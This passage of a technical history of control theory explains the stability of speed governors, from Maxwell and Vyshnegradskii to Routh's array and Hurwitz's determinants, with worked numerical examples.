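and the stability condition is Y² + Y > 4, so Y must be above about 1.56. With Y = 1, the roots are −2.315 and 0.157 ± 1.305i. The oscillation grows at a rate of 0.157 a second, and each swing, lasting about 4.8 seconds, is more than twice as large as the one before. With Y = 3, the roots are −3.468 and −0.266 ± 1.041i. The oscillation now decays at a rate of 0.266, and each swing is only a fifth as large as the one before.

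Thickening the liquid helps only up to a point. At Y = 40 the oscillation has disappeared, but the slowest part of the disturbance decays at a rate of only 0.113, because the ring takes so long to move the brake to its new position.

Maxwell was particularly interested in the effect of making the governor stronger. The next table keeps Y at 1 and raises G, the braking torque per unit of movement of the ring. Stability requires G to be below 2.

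| G | Real roots | Oscillation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.133, −0.587, −1.279 | none |
| 0.148 | −0.333 (twice), −1.333 | none |
| 0.5 | −1.565 | decays at 0.217 |
| 1 | −1.755 | decays at 0.123 |
| 2 | −2.000 | constant size |
| 4 | −2.315 | grows at 0.157 |

At first, a stronger brake makes the whole disturbance die away faster. It dies away fastest when G is about 0.148, where its slowest component decays at a rate of 0.333. Above that value the machine oscillates, and each further increase in G makes the oscillation last longer, until at G = 2 it stops dying away.

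The real root becomes more negative throughout the last four rows, so an inventor who followed only that root would think the governor was improving and keep strengthening the brake. The proof shows why this would be a mistake. The sum α + β equals a₁, which is 2 here for every value of G. Any increase in α, the decay rate of the steady part, therefore reduces β, which damps the oscillation, by the same amount.

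Jenkin's governor had adjustments that changed its regulating power. Maxwell reports that they could make the regulation more and more rapid, until the governor developed "a dancing motion" and the main shaft began to jerk. He took this as a sign that the real part of a pair of complex roots had become positive.

Maxwell does not say which constants the adjustments changed. Raising G or lowering Y would produce the effect, but raising F alone would not, since a larger F always helps to satisfy the condition. He also gives no measured values for the instrument, so the report supports his account of how a governor becomes unstable but does not test whether the formula predicts the right threshold.

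Maxwell's remedy was to add viscosity, by which he meant any resistance roughly proportional to speed, whatever its cause. Besides hanging the weight in liquid, he suggested attaching a closed vessel of viscous liquid to a revolving shaft. At a steady speed the liquid turns with the vessel and has no effect, but it resists any periodic change of speed. Oil in the bearings and other unavoidable resistances provide some viscosity too, so not every governor needs a special device. His equations leave out dry friction, so they do not describe the sticking and slipping that Siemens had blamed for the swings of steam engines.

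### Thomson's, Foucault's and Siemens's governors

Maxwell next turned to governors whose balls or other centrifugal pieces can move outwards. The physicists William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, and Léon Foucault had each designed one. In Watt's governor, the balls settle at a different height for each speed. Foucault used weights and levers to partly support the balls, leaving a downward force proportional to their depth below the pivot. The balls then balance at any height, but only at one speed. Above that speed they keep moving outwards, and below it they keep moving inwards. Thomson obtained a similar result with a spring.

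The moving balls also work a brake. Thomson's brake used friction, while Foucault's combined friction with a fan that takes in more or less air as the levers move. Because the balls can rest only at the normal speed, these machines also have integral action.

For small disturbances, let θ be the departure of the main shaft's angle and φ that of the balls from their steady positions. A and B are the moments of inertia for the two movements, X and Y are their viscosities, and G is the strength of the brake. When the balls move outwards, they increase A and slow the shaft, while a faster shaft throws them outwards. K measures this mutual effect. It is the rate at which A increases with φ, multiplied by the normal speed. Maxwell's equations are

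A d²θ/dt² + X dθ/dt + K dφ/dt + Gφ = 0 and B d²φ/dt² + Y dφ/dt − K dθ/dt = 0.

They lead to another cubic,

ABn³ + (AY + BX)n² + (XY + K²)n + GK = 0,

and the same proof gives the condition

(X/A + Y/B)(XY + K²) > GK.

Without viscosity, the n² term vanishes and the equation has the same form as that of an undamped telescope drive like Airy's, which is unstable at any brake strength. With A = B = K = 1 and both viscosities equal to 0.1, G must be below about 0.2 for stability. Doubling both viscosities roughly doubles this limit.

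The liquid governor in Siemens's 1866 paper used a spinning cup, open at the bottom and standing in a bath of liquid. When the cup turns, the liquid inside climbs its walls. It reaches the brim at a speed of ω = √(2gh)/r, where h is the brim's height above the bath and r is the brim's radius, whatever the liquid's density. Surplus driving power then throws more liquid over the edge instead of making the cup turn much faster. For a small clock with a cup 4 centimetres across, Siemens calculated 6.9 revolutions a second but measured 7.5. He attributed the difference to the hole in the cup's bottom, which the formula ignored.

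The cup still has to turn slightly faster to throw out more liquid, so Siemens connected it to its shaft by a screw and a spring. When the driving power rises, the shaft gets ahead of the cup and the screw lowers the cup into the bath, so the liquid has less height to climb. Siemens argued that with the right spring, this would cancel the extra speed needed for the overflow and keep the rotation strictly uniform.

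In *Referee's report by George Biddell Airy, on a paper 'On uniform rotation'* (1866), Airy considered part of the theory doubtful, preferred Siemens's older chronometric governor and advised the Royal Society against printing the paper in its *Philosophical Transactions*, but the Society printed it. Maxwell's analysis supports a more limited criticism. He found that perfectly constant speed requires a particular relation between the amount of overflow and its velocity, which would probably be hard to achieve. With a uniform rim, the speed should instead reach a maximum at a certain driving power, as Siemens's measurements seemed to show. Maxwell still called the results very good over a considerable range of power.

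Maxwell found that small disturbances of the liquid governor generally obey a fourth-order equation, one order higher than he could handle. Choosing a suitable average overflow reduces the equation to third order.

Maxwell ended the paper with differential gearing, which Siemens had used to connect an engine to a pendulum. A sudden jolt to the machine can pass through such gears and disturb the governor. Maxwell showed that if the masses of the gears satisfy a certain relation, a jolt acts on the valve immediately but does not push the governor. A bat that strikes a ball at the right point does not sting the hand for the same reason.

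### The combined governor and the appeal to mathematicians

The most difficult machine in the paper joined Thomson's governor to Jenkin's. Thomson's balls worked a brake on a movable wheel, and the wheel in turn worked a steam valve or a more powerful brake. Someone had already built and used this combination. It has three moving parts that affect each other, the main shaft, the centrifugal arm and the wheel, so there are three equations of motion. Let ψ be the departure of the wheel's angle, C its moment of inertia and Z its viscosity. T is the strength of Thomson's brake and J that of Jenkin's. The other letters keep their meanings from Thomson's governor. Then

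A d²θ/dt² + X dθ/dt + K dφ/dt + Tφ + Jψ = 0,

B d²φ/dt² + Y dφ/dt − K dθ/dt = 0,

C d²ψ/dt² + Z dψ/dt − Tφ = 0.

Eliminating the three angles gives an equation of the fifth degree, which Maxwell wrote as

n⁵ + pn⁴ + qn³ + rn² + sn + t = 0.

The coefficients come from the machine's constants. For example, p = X/A + Y/B + Z/C, s = KTZ/(ABC) and t = KTJ/(ABC).

No general formula made up of ordinary arithmetic and roots can solve an equation of the fifth degree. Maxwell did not need the solutions, only the signs of their real parts, but he could not find a complete test for those either. He found two conditions that every stable machine of this kind must meet:

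pq > r and ps > t.

He described them as the stability conditions of the two governors taken separately, and admitted that he could not show they were sufficient.

They are not. Set A, B, C, X, Y, Z, K and J all equal to 1, and T equal to 2. The equation becomes

n⁵ + 3n⁴ + 4n³ + 4n² + 2n + 2 = 0.

Here pq is 12 and r is 4, while ps is 6 and t is 2, so both conditions hold by a wide margin. Yet two of the roots are about 0.139 ± 0.805i, and each swing is nearly three times as large as the one before. Thomson's governor would be stable alone with these values, since its condition reduces to 4 > 2. Jenkin's would also be stable with all its constants equal to 1, as the earlier table shows. An engineer could therefore find each governor stable when tested separately and still build a combination that hunts.

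Near the beginning of the paper, Maxwell wrote that he had not been able to determine the conditions completely for equations above the third degree, and hoped that the subject would "obtain the attention of mathematicians". In 1877 Edward Routh, who had beaten Maxwell to first place in the Cambridge mathematics examination of 1854, published a test for equations of any degree.

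## Vyshnegradskii's rules for the steam engine

Most of the machines in Maxwell's paper held their speed with a brake. This suits a laboratory instrument, but in a mill the friction wastes steam. In 1876 the Russian engineer Ivan Vyshnegradskii analysed the ordinary steam engine, whose governor moves the steam valve directly. He was then director of the St Petersburg Technological Institute and had rebuilt many of the Russian artillery's factories, according to Grigorian's biography, *Vyshnegradsky, Ivan Alekseevich*. An Open University summary quoted by The Science Bookstore describes him as unaware of Maxwell's work.

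Grigorian writes that earlier researchers had studied the engine and the regulator separately, and the regulator only at rest. This overlooks Airy and Maxwell, though neither had worked out the stability of a mill engine. Vyshnegradskii published a short French summary in 1876, and longer versions followed in Russian, German and French.

### One equation for the balls, one for the flywheel

Sotomayor, Mello and Braga (2006), in *Stability and Hopf Bifurcation in the Watt Governor System*, use a modern form of the model. The balls hang on light arms of length l at an angle φ to the spindle. Each ball has mass m, and a viscous resistance of b times its speed opposes its swing in or out. The flywheel has moment of inertia I and turns at speed Ω, while the spindle turns c times as fast. The steam supplies a torque of μ cos φ, which falls as the arms rise and close the valve. The load resists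 with a torque F. The two equations are

d²φ/dt² = c²Ω² sin φ cos φ − (g/l) sin φ − (b/m) dφ/dt and I dΩ/dt = μ cos φ − F.

The right side of the equation for the balls contains the outward push of rotation, the pull of gravity and the damping. Any surplus torque accelerates the flywheel. Only the valve corrects the speed, because in the model neither the load nor the steam's push depends directly on speed.

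In steady running both right-hand sides are zero, so cos φ₀ = F/μ and c²Ω₀² = g/(l cos φ₀). The second result is the height formula h = g/ω² again, since l cos φ₀ is the height of the pivot above the balls. Now let u be a small departure of the arms from φ₀ and w a small departure of the flywheel from Ω₀. Ball and Holmes, in *Dynamical Systems, Stability, and Chaos*, linearise the equations step by step for arms of unit length. For any length the result is

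d²u/dt² = −(g sin²φ₀/(l cos φ₀)) u − (b/m) du/dt + (2g sin φ₀/(lΩ₀)) w and dw/dt = −(μ sin φ₀/I) u.

If both departures vary as e^(λt), these combine into the characteristic equation λ³ + a₁λ² + a₂λ + a₃ = 0, where

a₁ = b/m, a₂ = g sin²φ₀/(l cos φ₀) and a₃ = 2gμ sin²φ₀/(lIΩ₀).

All three coefficients are positive, so the engine is stable exactly when a₁a₂ is greater than a₃, by the same proof as for Jenkin's governor. This condition simplifies to bI/m > 2F/Ω₀.

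The right-hand side is closely related to the lasting error. Sotomayor and colleagues define the non-uniformity η as the change in the engine's settled speed for each unit of change in the load. In this engine the settled speed varies as 1/√F, so a load 10% lighter raises it by about 5%, and η = Ω₀/(2F). The stability condition is therefore

bIη/m > 1.

In words, the damping times the flywheel's inertia times the non-uniformity, divided by the mass of a ball, must exceed 1.

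In this engine, Iη is the flywheel's kinetic energy divided by the power the engine delivers, which is how long the stored energy could supply the load at the normal rate. The ratio m/b is the time in which friction alone would slow a moving ball to about 37% of its speed. The engine is stable if m/b is shorter than Iη, meaning that friction would slow the balls faster than the load could use up the flywheel's energy.

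Sotomayor and colleagues show that the same condition holds for any valve whose torque falls smoothly as the arms rise, any smooth gearing and a general law of friction. The damping b is then the slope of the friction force at zero speed. For a paddle whose resistance grows with the square of its speed, that slope is zero, so the paddle would limit a large swing but would not stop a small one from starting.

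### Four improvements that can cause hunting

Åström lists four design rules, one for each quantity in the condition. Heavier balls and weaker damping both harm stability because the balls take longer to stop. A lighter flywheel harms it because the flywheel gains or loses more speed while the balls are still moving to their new position. Reducing the speed error also harms it because the valve must respond more strongly to a given movement of the balls, so a ball that travels too far causes a larger surplus or shortage of steam.

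A designer could have had a good reason for each of these changes. Heavier balls pull harder on a stiff valve, smoother joints wear less, a lighter flywheel costs less, and customers wanted steadier speeds. An engine that delivers 20 kilowatts might have a flywheel that stores 100 kilojoules, enough for five seconds of work. If the balls have a mass of 5 kilograms each and b is 1.5 newtons for each metre per second, the product bIη/m is 1.5.

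Suppose the maker now increases the mass of the balls by 15% and reduces the damping, the flywheel's inertia and the non-uniformity by 15% each. The engine remains stable after any one or two of these changes, so testing them one at a time would not reveal a problem, but it hunts after any three. With all four, the product is 0.80.

Sotomayor and colleagues repeat the common account that design improvements made governed engines less reliable towards the middle of the nineteenth century. Vyshnegradskii's condition shows how this could have happened without any decline in workmanship, but it doesn't show how often it did.

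By the same reasoning, Porter's central weight increases the damping a governor needs. With equal arms and links at 30 degrees to the spindle, a 40-kilogram weight makes a pair of 5-kilogram balls as hard to set moving in or out as a pair of 25-kilogram balls. Since the weight leaves the percentage error unchanged, the governor needs five times as much damping to keep the same margin of stability.

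If η is zero, the product is zero too, and no amount of damping makes the engine stable. Maxwell found stable governors that left no lasting error, but the machines were different. In Jenkin's governor, the rubbing of the balls also slowed the shaft directly, whereas Vyshnegradskii's flywheel has no such resistance. His rule against removing the error altogether therefore applies strictly only to an engine whose load does not resist a rise in speed.

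### Reading the diagram

A cubic with three adjustable coefficients does not fit on a flat chart. Vyshnegradskii removed one coefficient by changing the unit of time. Let k be the cube root of a₃ and write λ = kz. Dividing the characteristic equation by a₃ then gives

z³ + xz² + yz + 1 = 0, where x = a₁/k and y = a₂/k².

Because k is positive, the real part of each z has the same sign as the real part of the λ it replaces, so the change of unit does not affect stability. The condition a₁a₂ > a₃ becomes xy > 1.

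Each engine is now a single point on a sheet of graph paper, with x across and y upwards. An engineer calculates x and y from the machine's dimensions and checks which side of the curve xy = 1 the point falls on. The engine hunts if the point is below the curve. If the point is above it, a disturbance dies away, usually as a shrinking oscillation. A further region has its tip at x = 3, y = 3 and opens upwards and to the right. All three roots are real and negative there, so the disturbance dies away without sustained swinging.

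If the example engine's spindle turns at 36 revolutions a minute with the arms at 30 degrees, then a₁ is 0.3, a₂ is 3.55 and a₃ is 0.711. These values determine the engine's position on the diagram. The table compares two simpler points with the engine before and after the four changes.

| Engine | x | y | xy | Roots z | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily damped | 4 | 4 | 16 | −0.38, −1, −2.62 | smooth return |
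| Moderately damped | 2 | 2 | 4 | −1, −0.5 ± 0.87i | quickly shrinking oscillation |
| Example, original | 0.34 | 4.46 | 1.50 | −0.23, −0.06 ± 2.11i | slowly shrinking oscillation |
| Example, after four changes | 0.22 | 3.59 | 0.80 | −0.28, 0.03 ± 1.90i | growing oscillation |

In ordinary time, the original engine swings once every 3.3 seconds, and each swing is about 15% smaller than the one before. The altered engine swings at almost the same rate, but each swing is about 9% larger than the one before, so the swings more than double in size in half a minute.

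The diagram also shows how to repair the engine. Damping appears only in x, so adding a piston in oil moves the point straight to the right. The altered engine crosses the curve when x reaches 0.28, which takes 25% more damping. To reach the region of smooth return, it would need between about 15.5 and 17 times its present damping. With more than that, the point leaves the region on the far side, and slow oscillations appear because the balls take too long to move the valve. The engineer can compare such changes without solving a new cubic each time. Aurel Stodola later used the diagram for water turbines.

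### What dry friction does to the rules

Vyshnegradskii left dry friction out of his stability calculation. In the units of the diagram, the equations with dry friction are

d²u/dt² + x du/dt + yu = w − f and dw/dt = −u.

Again u is the displacement of the balls and w the error in speed, both suitably scaled. The dry friction f opposes the motion with a fixed magnitude k′. When the balls are at rest, f takes whatever value between −k′ and k′ is needed to hold them there. Without f, the equations reduce to z³ + xz² + yz + 1 = 0 as before.

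Dry friction gives the governor a band of resting speeds, instead of a single one, within which it leaves errors uncorrected. It can rest whenever u is zero, so that the steam matches the load, and the speed error is no larger than k′.

*The birth of the global stability theory and the theory of hidden oscillations* (Kuznetsov, Lobachev and colleagues, 2021) traces the dispute that followed. Vyshnegradskii believed, on engineering grounds, that an engine meeting his condition would settle from any starting state. In 1885 the French engineer Henri Léauté showed that governors with dry friction could keep moving indefinitely. The Russian scientist Nikolai Zhukovsky cited this work against Vyshnegradskii's method and asked for a rigorous treatment of large motions with friction included.

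A. A. Andronov and A. G. Mayer proved in the 1940s that if x and y are positive and xy is greater than 1, every motion of these equations ends in the band of resting states, however large the initial disturbance. Dry friction of this kind may therefore leave an engine that meets Vyshnegradskii's condition running at slightly the wrong speed, but it cannot make the engine hunt. Furtat and Kuznetsov (2025), in *Divergence Method to Stability Study of Andronov-Vyshnegradsky Problem. Hidden Oscillations*, reach the same boundary by a different method.

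Computer simulations can easily give the wrong answer here. In *Theory of Differential Inclusions and Its Application in Mechanics*, Kiseleva, Kuznetsov and Leonov (2018) simulated a governor with xy = 1.65 using a standard equation solver. The solver produced a lasting oscillation, which the theorem rules out. The program set friction to zero whenever the balls stopped, so they could never stick. When Kiseleva and colleagues allowed the friction at rest to take any value up to its limit, the simulated governor settled.

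Below the curve xy = 1, the linear equations predict growing swings, but dry friction can still make a governor settle after a small disturbance. Furtat and Kuznetsov give the example x = 1, y = 0.75. The balls stick and slip from side to side, but a calculation from the equations above shows that for small movements each stop is about 5% closer to the correct position than the last. In a large swing, the viscous resistance and the other forces are much greater but the dry friction is no stronger, so it cannot remove enough energy to keep the swing from growing. At x = 1, y = 0.5, the governor fails to settle even after a small disturbance.

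An engineer who cleaned and polished the joints of such a governor might therefore see it start to hunt, although its position on the diagram had been unsafe all along. This partly supports the old belief that friction steadied rough governors. But the protection was unreliable, because a heavy enough jolt could overcome it.

Andronov and Mayer's theorem also depends on their simple law of friction. Many real joints need more force to start moving than to keep moving, which can sustain the limit cycle of sticking and slipping described earlier. The theorem covers only governors that move the valve directly. Kuznetsov and colleagues note that a model of Watt's governor with a separate servo motor to drive the valve can have hidden oscillations. A small disturbance from rest does not set these off, so a search that starts near the resting state will miss them.

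### When a large disturbance defeats the test

Andronov and Mayer kept the linearised model and added dry friction. Sotomayor and colleagues left out dry friction but kept the squares, sines and cosines of the original equations, and found that Vyshnegradskii's belief can then be wrong.

When the damping falls below its critical value, a pair of roots acquires a positive real part, an event called a Hopf bifurcation. This can happen in two ways. If the arms normally stand more than 39.23 degrees from the spindle, an engine with slightly too little damping settles into a small, steady oscillation. In theory, this hunting gives some warning, because it starts small and grows as the damping falls further. Ball and Holmes calculate an example of this widening oscillation. With still less damping, the regular oscillation itself becomes unstable.

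With the arms closer to the spindle, the change can be more dangerous. For some settings, an engine with slightly more than the critical damping has an unstable periodic motion around its steady state, a swing at which the energy gained from the engine exactly balances the energy lost to friction. A slightly smaller swing dies away, and a slightly larger one grows. The engine passes Vyshnegradskii's test, and the balls settle after a nudge, but a sudden large change of load can push the motion past this critical size.

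Whether this happens depends on the normal angle of the arms and on the quantity α = clμ/(gI), a measure of the strength of the steam relative to the inertia of the flywheel. For arms at 30 degrees, Sotomayor and colleagues' formula gives the dangerous behaviour whenever α is below about 0.84, and in the example engine α is only about 0.035. A heavier flywheel is the most obvious way to help an engine pass the linear test, but it also reduces α, which can put the engine in the range where passing the test does not rule out the dangerous behaviour.

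Balancing the energy gained and lost over one cycle gives an estimate of the size of the dividing swing for the example engine. If the damping is set so that bIη/m is 1.017, just above the threshold, the dividing swing carries the arms between about 18 and 41 degrees. A disturbance that moved them by one or two degrees would die away, but one that threw them well beyond this range would start a growing oscillation. The theorem applies only close to the critical damping. The dividing swing shrinks to nothing as the damping approaches that value, so an engine that barely passes the test has the least protection against a jolt.

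Marcondes, Comassetto and colleagues (2018), in *Extensive numerical study and circuitry implementation of the Watt governor model*, mapped the behaviour of the same equations more widely. For each of three maps, they varied two settings and solved the equations for 360,000 combinations. Some combinations gave steady running, some gave repeating oscillations, and others gave chaotic motion, which never repeats and in which tiny initial differences grow rapidly. An electronic circuit built to obey the same equations agreed well with the calculations, but the team did not test a mechanical governor, whose stops and sticking joints would limit many of these motions.

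## A test for machines with many parts: Routh and Hurwitz

The stability conditions that Maxwell and Vyshnegradskii found apply to characteristic equations of the third degree, and just a few more moving parts can raise a machine's equation above that. A part whose position and speed both matter, such as a governor's balls or a brake ring, adds two to the degree, while a flywheel, for which only speed matters, adds one. A steam engine with a Watt governor therefore has an equation of degree three, and Maxwell's combined governor, with its shaft, arm and wheel, has one of degree five.

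Paolo Ruffini and Niels Abel had proved early in the nineteenth century that there is no general formula for the roots of equations above the fourth degree. An engineer could still find the roots of a particular equation by successive approximation. This would show whether a machine with one set of dimensions was stable, but not which dimension to change or by how much.

A stability test needs only the signs of the roots' real parts. For the quadratic n² + bn + c, both real parts are negative exactly when b and c are positive, so the test doesn't require taking a square root.

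Part of this rule holds for every degree. If all the roots have negative real parts, the polynomial is a product of factors of the form n + α and n² + βn + γ, in which α, β and γ are positive. The product of such factors has only positive coefficients, so a missing or negative coefficient proves that the machine is not stable. But positive coefficients do not prove that it is stable. A control textbook from Toronto Metropolitan University gives the example n³ + n² + 2n + 8, whose roots are −2 and 0.5 ± 1.94i.

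### The Adams Prize of 1877

Cambridge University founded the Adams Prize in 1848 to celebrate the discovery of Neptune, whose position John Adams had calculated. Maxwell's essay on Saturn's rings had won it in 1857. In 1875 the university set "The Criterion of Dynamical Stability" as the subject for the next award. Maxwell signed the announcement, along with the physicist George Stokes and Airy's old colleague Challis.

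*James Clerk Maxwell, a precursor of system identification and control science* traces the question to the appeal to mathematicians in *On Governors*. Maxwell's signature makes this plausible, but there was also another reason to ask it. Joseph Larmor's obituary of the winner, *Edward John Routh, 1831—1907*, connects the subject with a debate of the early 1870s about whether spinning parts hidden inside matter could explain why it appears to be at rest. The explanation works only if the hidden motion lasts, so physicists needed a general way to tell whether a steady motion, such as that of a governed engine, would last.

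Edward Routh was well prepared for it. Bissell writes that he had been interested in stability for several years and already had a solution for a fifth-order system. He was also connected to the subject by marriage. *Routh, Edward John* (Fuller, 2004) recounts that he turned down a post under Airy at Greenwich in 1857, but met Airy's eldest daughter there and married her in 1864. He earned his living by coaching Cambridge students for their mathematics examinations, often about 100 at a time. He wrote almost the whole essay during 1876, and it appeared the next year as *A Treatise on the Stability of a Given State of Motion*.

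One part of the essay extends a method of Joseph-Louis Lagrange. A system at rest is stable if its potential energy is at a minimum, like a ball at the bottom of a bowl. Routh applied the same idea to systems with steadily rotating parts by adding the effect of the rotation to the potential energy. In Airy's equation for a revolving pendulum, this total consists of the second and third terms, and it is lowest at the steady angle. A small disturbance of the pendulum therefore cannot grow unless something supplies energy. In a governed engine, however, steam constantly supplies energy and friction removes it, so Routh could not use this method to determine whether the engine hunts. He had to examine the roots of the characteristic equation instead, which took up most of the essay.

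### Routh's array, row by row

Routh's test uses a triangular table of numbers, now called the Routh array. Take the equation

n⁵ + n⁴ + 3n³ + 2n² + 3n + 2 = 0.

All its coefficients are positive. It also meets both conditions Maxwell found for the fifth degree, since pq (3) is greater than r (2) and ps (3) is greater than t (2).

To begin the array, write the coefficients alternately in two rows. The top row holds those of n⁵, n³ and n, and the row beneath it holds those of n⁴ and n² and the constant term. Every later row comes from the two rows immediately above it. If these are a, b, c and d, e, f, the new row is

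(db − ae)/d, (dc − af)/d,

and so on, with zeros for any missing entries.

| Row | Entries | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| n⁵ | 1, 3, 3 | from the equation |
| n⁴ | 1, 2, 2 | from the equation |
| n³ | 1, 1 | (1×3 − 1×2)/1 and (1×3 − 1×2)/1 |
| n² | 1, 2 | (1×2 − 1×1)/1 and (1×2 − 1×0)/1 |
| n¹ | −1 | (1×1 − 1×2)/1 |
| n⁰ | 2 | (−1×2 − 1×0)/(−1) |

The machine is stable if and only if the numbers in the first column all have the same sign. Otherwise, the number of sign changes equals the number of roots with positive real parts. Here the column is 1, 1, 1, 1, −1, 2, which changes sign twice, so two roots have positive real parts. An equation with only positive coefficients cannot have a positive real root, so these two must be a complex pair, and the machine hunts.

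This equation is easy to check because it factors into n² + n + 2 and n³ + n + 1. It meets both of Maxwell's conditions, but its growing pair of roots, about 0.341 ± 1.162i, makes each swing more than six times as large as the one before.

For the cubic n³ + a₁n² + a₂n + a₃, the first column is 1, a₁, (a₁a₂ − a₃)/a₁ and a₃. These are all positive exactly when a₁ and a₃ are positive and a₁a₂ is greater than a₃, so the array reproduces Maxwell's condition. For the fourth degree, with a₄ as the constant term, the coefficients must be positive and must also satisfy

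(a₁a₂ − a₃)a₃ > a₁²a₄.

Maxwell had lacked this condition when he reached the fourth-order equation of Siemens's liquid governor.

Routh also found two shortcuts for an engineer who only wants to know whether a machine is stable. The engineer can skip the divisions, because in a stable machine every divisor is positive and cannot affect a sign. The engineer can also stop at the first negative number in any column, because in a stable machine the whole array is positive.

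### Why the signs count the roots

The easiest way to see why the array works is to follow an angle. If we set n = iy, where y is a real number, and increase y from a very large negative value to a very large positive one, the value of the polynomial traces a path across the complex plane, where the horizontal axis shows the real part and the vertical axis shows the imaginary part.

A polynomial is a product of factors n − r, one for each root r, so its angle is the sum of their angles. As y increases, each factor makes half a turn, anticlockwise if its root has a negative real part and clockwise if the real part is positive. For a stable fifth-degree equation, the path therefore makes five anticlockwise half-turns around zero, and each unstable root lowers this total by two.

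In the example, the real part of the path is y⁴ − 2y² + 2, which equals (y² − 1)² + 1 and is therefore never less than 1. The whole path lies to the right of zero and makes only one half-turn. A stable equation would give four more half-turns, so this one has two unstable roots.

Routh counted the roots with positive real parts using only the polynomial's coefficients. He started from a theorem of Augustin-Louis Cauchy, which gives the number of roots inside a closed curve from the signs of the polynomial's real and imaginary parts along it. Routh's curve was a semicircle, closed along the imaginary axis and large enough to enclose every root with a positive real part. He then counted the sign changes along the straight side by repeated division, using a method Charles Sturm had developed for real roots.

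The rows of the array record these divisions. The top row of the example stands for n⁵ + 3n³ + 3n and the next row for n⁴ + 2n² + 2. Dividing the first polynomial by the second gives n with a remainder of n³ + n, whose coefficients, 1 and 1, form the n³ row. Dividing n⁴ + 2n² + 2 by n³ + n leaves n² + 2, whose coefficients, 1 and 2, form the n² row. The divisions continue in this way until the remainder is a constant.

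### Finding the limit of a setting

A designer can leave one of the machine's constants as a letter and use the array to find its safe range. The combined governor that hunted in the earlier example had T equal to 2 and every other constant equal to 1. If J, the strength of Jenkin's brake, is now free to vary, the equation becomes

n⁵ + 3n⁴ + 4n³ + 4n² + 2n + 2J = 0.

The first column of the array contains 1, 3, 8/3 and (7 + 3J)/4, then an entry for the n¹ row, then 2J. Only the n¹ entry can become negative when J is positive. It is positive when

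J² + 10J − 7 < 0,

which means that J must be below about 0.66. Maxwell's two conditions allow any J below 3. A designer who treated them as sufficient could have made the brake more than four times too strong.

At the limit, the n¹ row is zero, and the row above it gives the speed of the hunting. Setting (7 + 3J)n²/4 + 2J equal to zero, with J at its limit, gives n = ±0.77i, so the governor swings once every 8.2 seconds, and the swings neither grow nor die out. In general, a row of zeros means that some roots come in pairs with opposite signs, so the machine cannot be stable. A machine also fails the test if a row starts with a zero but has other entries that are not zero.

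### Stodola's water turbine

The problem came up again in Zurich in the 1890s, when Aurel Stodola, who became a professor at the city's Polytechnic in 1892, was studying the speed control of high-pressure water turbines. According to the biographical entry *Stodola, Aurel Boleslav*, he derived the differential equations for hydroelectric plants, analysed their stability and checked his results at a power plant.

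A long column of water makes a turbine harder to govern than a steam engine. When the gate at the bottom of the pipe begins to close, the moving water pushes against it and the pressure rises, so the turbine can briefly receive more power instead of less.

Stodola began with a third-order model, which he could place on Vyshnegradskii's diagram. Åström credits him with two simplifications. Stodola expressed every departure from a normal value as a percentage of that value, which removed the units. He also described each part of the plant by a time constant, which measures how slowly that part responds.

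A model much smaller than Stodola's shows the benefit. Let w be the departure of the speed from normal, g that of the gate opening, q that of the flow and h that of the water pressure at the turbine, each as a fraction of its normal value. For small changes, q = g + h/2, and the power changes by q + h. Let T be the time in which the normal pressure would bring the water in the pipe from rest to its usual speed. Let M be the time in which the normal driving torque would do the same for the turbine. If the speed itself has no effect on the driving torque or the load, then

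T dq/dt = −h and M dw/dt = q + h.

Suppose that the governor closes the gate by k% for each 1% of excess speed, so that g = −kw. The characteristic equation is then

MTn² + 2(M − kT)n + 2k = 0,

and the turbine is stable only if k is less than M/T. The two time constants therefore set the highest safe gain, whatever the size of the plant. In a pipe 1,000 metres long with a drop of 200 metres, water moving at 3 metres a second has a T of about 1.5 seconds. If M is 6 seconds, k must stay below about 4. By the same linear estimate, a sudden loss of the whole load would leave the turbine running at least 25% too fast.

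Stodola's remedy was an inertia governor, which also responds to how fast the speed is changing. Åström notes that it had no integral action but allowed a significantly higher gain. The small model gives a similar result. If the gate follows g = −kw − d dw/dt, the limit on k rises from M/T to (M + d)/T, as long as d is less than half of M. With d equal to 2.4 seconds, k can approach 5.6, and the lasting error after a complete loss of load falls to about 18%. If d exceeds half of M, the response to acceleration is itself enough to make the turbine unstable.

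Time constants also helped Stodola to reduce the number of equations. If one part responds much faster than the rest, an engineer can treat its response as immediate and lower the degree. This shortcut can hide an instability, however. Consider a lightly damped loop with the equation n² + 0.1n + 1 = 0, which swings about once every 6.3 seconds and gradually settles. Suppose that the correction passes through a relay with a time constant of τ. The equation becomes

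τn³ + (1 + 0.1τ)n² + 0.1n + 1 = 0,

and the loop hunts once τ exceeds about 0.1 seconds. An engineer might well have ignored a part that responds in a sixtieth of the time of one swing.

A more realistic model of Stodola's turbine was seventh-order, according to Bissell, and Vyshnegradskii's diagram could not represent it. Stodola took the general problem to the mathematician Adolf Hurwitz, who had joined the Polytechnic in the same year as him.

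### Hurwitz's determinants

Hurwitz soon found an answer, which Stodola published without a proof in an engineering journal in 1894. The proof followed in 1895 in Hurwitz's *Ueber die Bedingungen, unter welchen eine Gleichung nur Wurzeln mit negativen reellen Theilen besitzt* ("On the conditions under which an equation has only roots with negative real parts").

Hurwitz's test uses determinants. The determinant of a square table of numbers is a single number calculated from all of them. For a table with the rows a, b and c, d, it is ad − bc. The equation's coefficients, from the highest power down, are a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, with a₀ positive. *Hurwitz criterion*, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, defines a square table with a₁, a₃, a₅ and so on in the first row and a₀, a₂, a₄ and so on in the second. Each further pair of rows repeats the pair above, shifted one place to the right. For a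 cubic, the table is as follows.

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | a₃ | 0 |
| a₀ | a₂ | 0 |
| 0 | a₁ | a₃ |

Now take the square blocks that start in the top left-hand corner, of one row, two rows, three rows and so on. The machine is stable if and only if all their determinants are positive. For the cubic they are

Δ₁ = a₁, Δ₂ = a₁a₂ − a₀a₃ and Δ₃ = a₃Δ₂.

When a₀ = 1, this is Maxwell's condition. Hurwitz's second determinant, Δ₂, is xy − 1 in Vyshnegradskii's units, so it is zero along the curve on the diagram.

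For n³ + n² + 2n + 8, the unstable cubic with positive coefficients, the determinants are 1, −6 and −48. Dividing each later determinant by the one before it, and putting a₀ at the front, gives 1, 1, −6 and 8. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Routh theorem* states that if no determinant is zero, the number of sign changes in this sequence equals the number of roots with positive real parts. The sequence changes sign twice, which matches the two roots 0.5 ± 1.94i.

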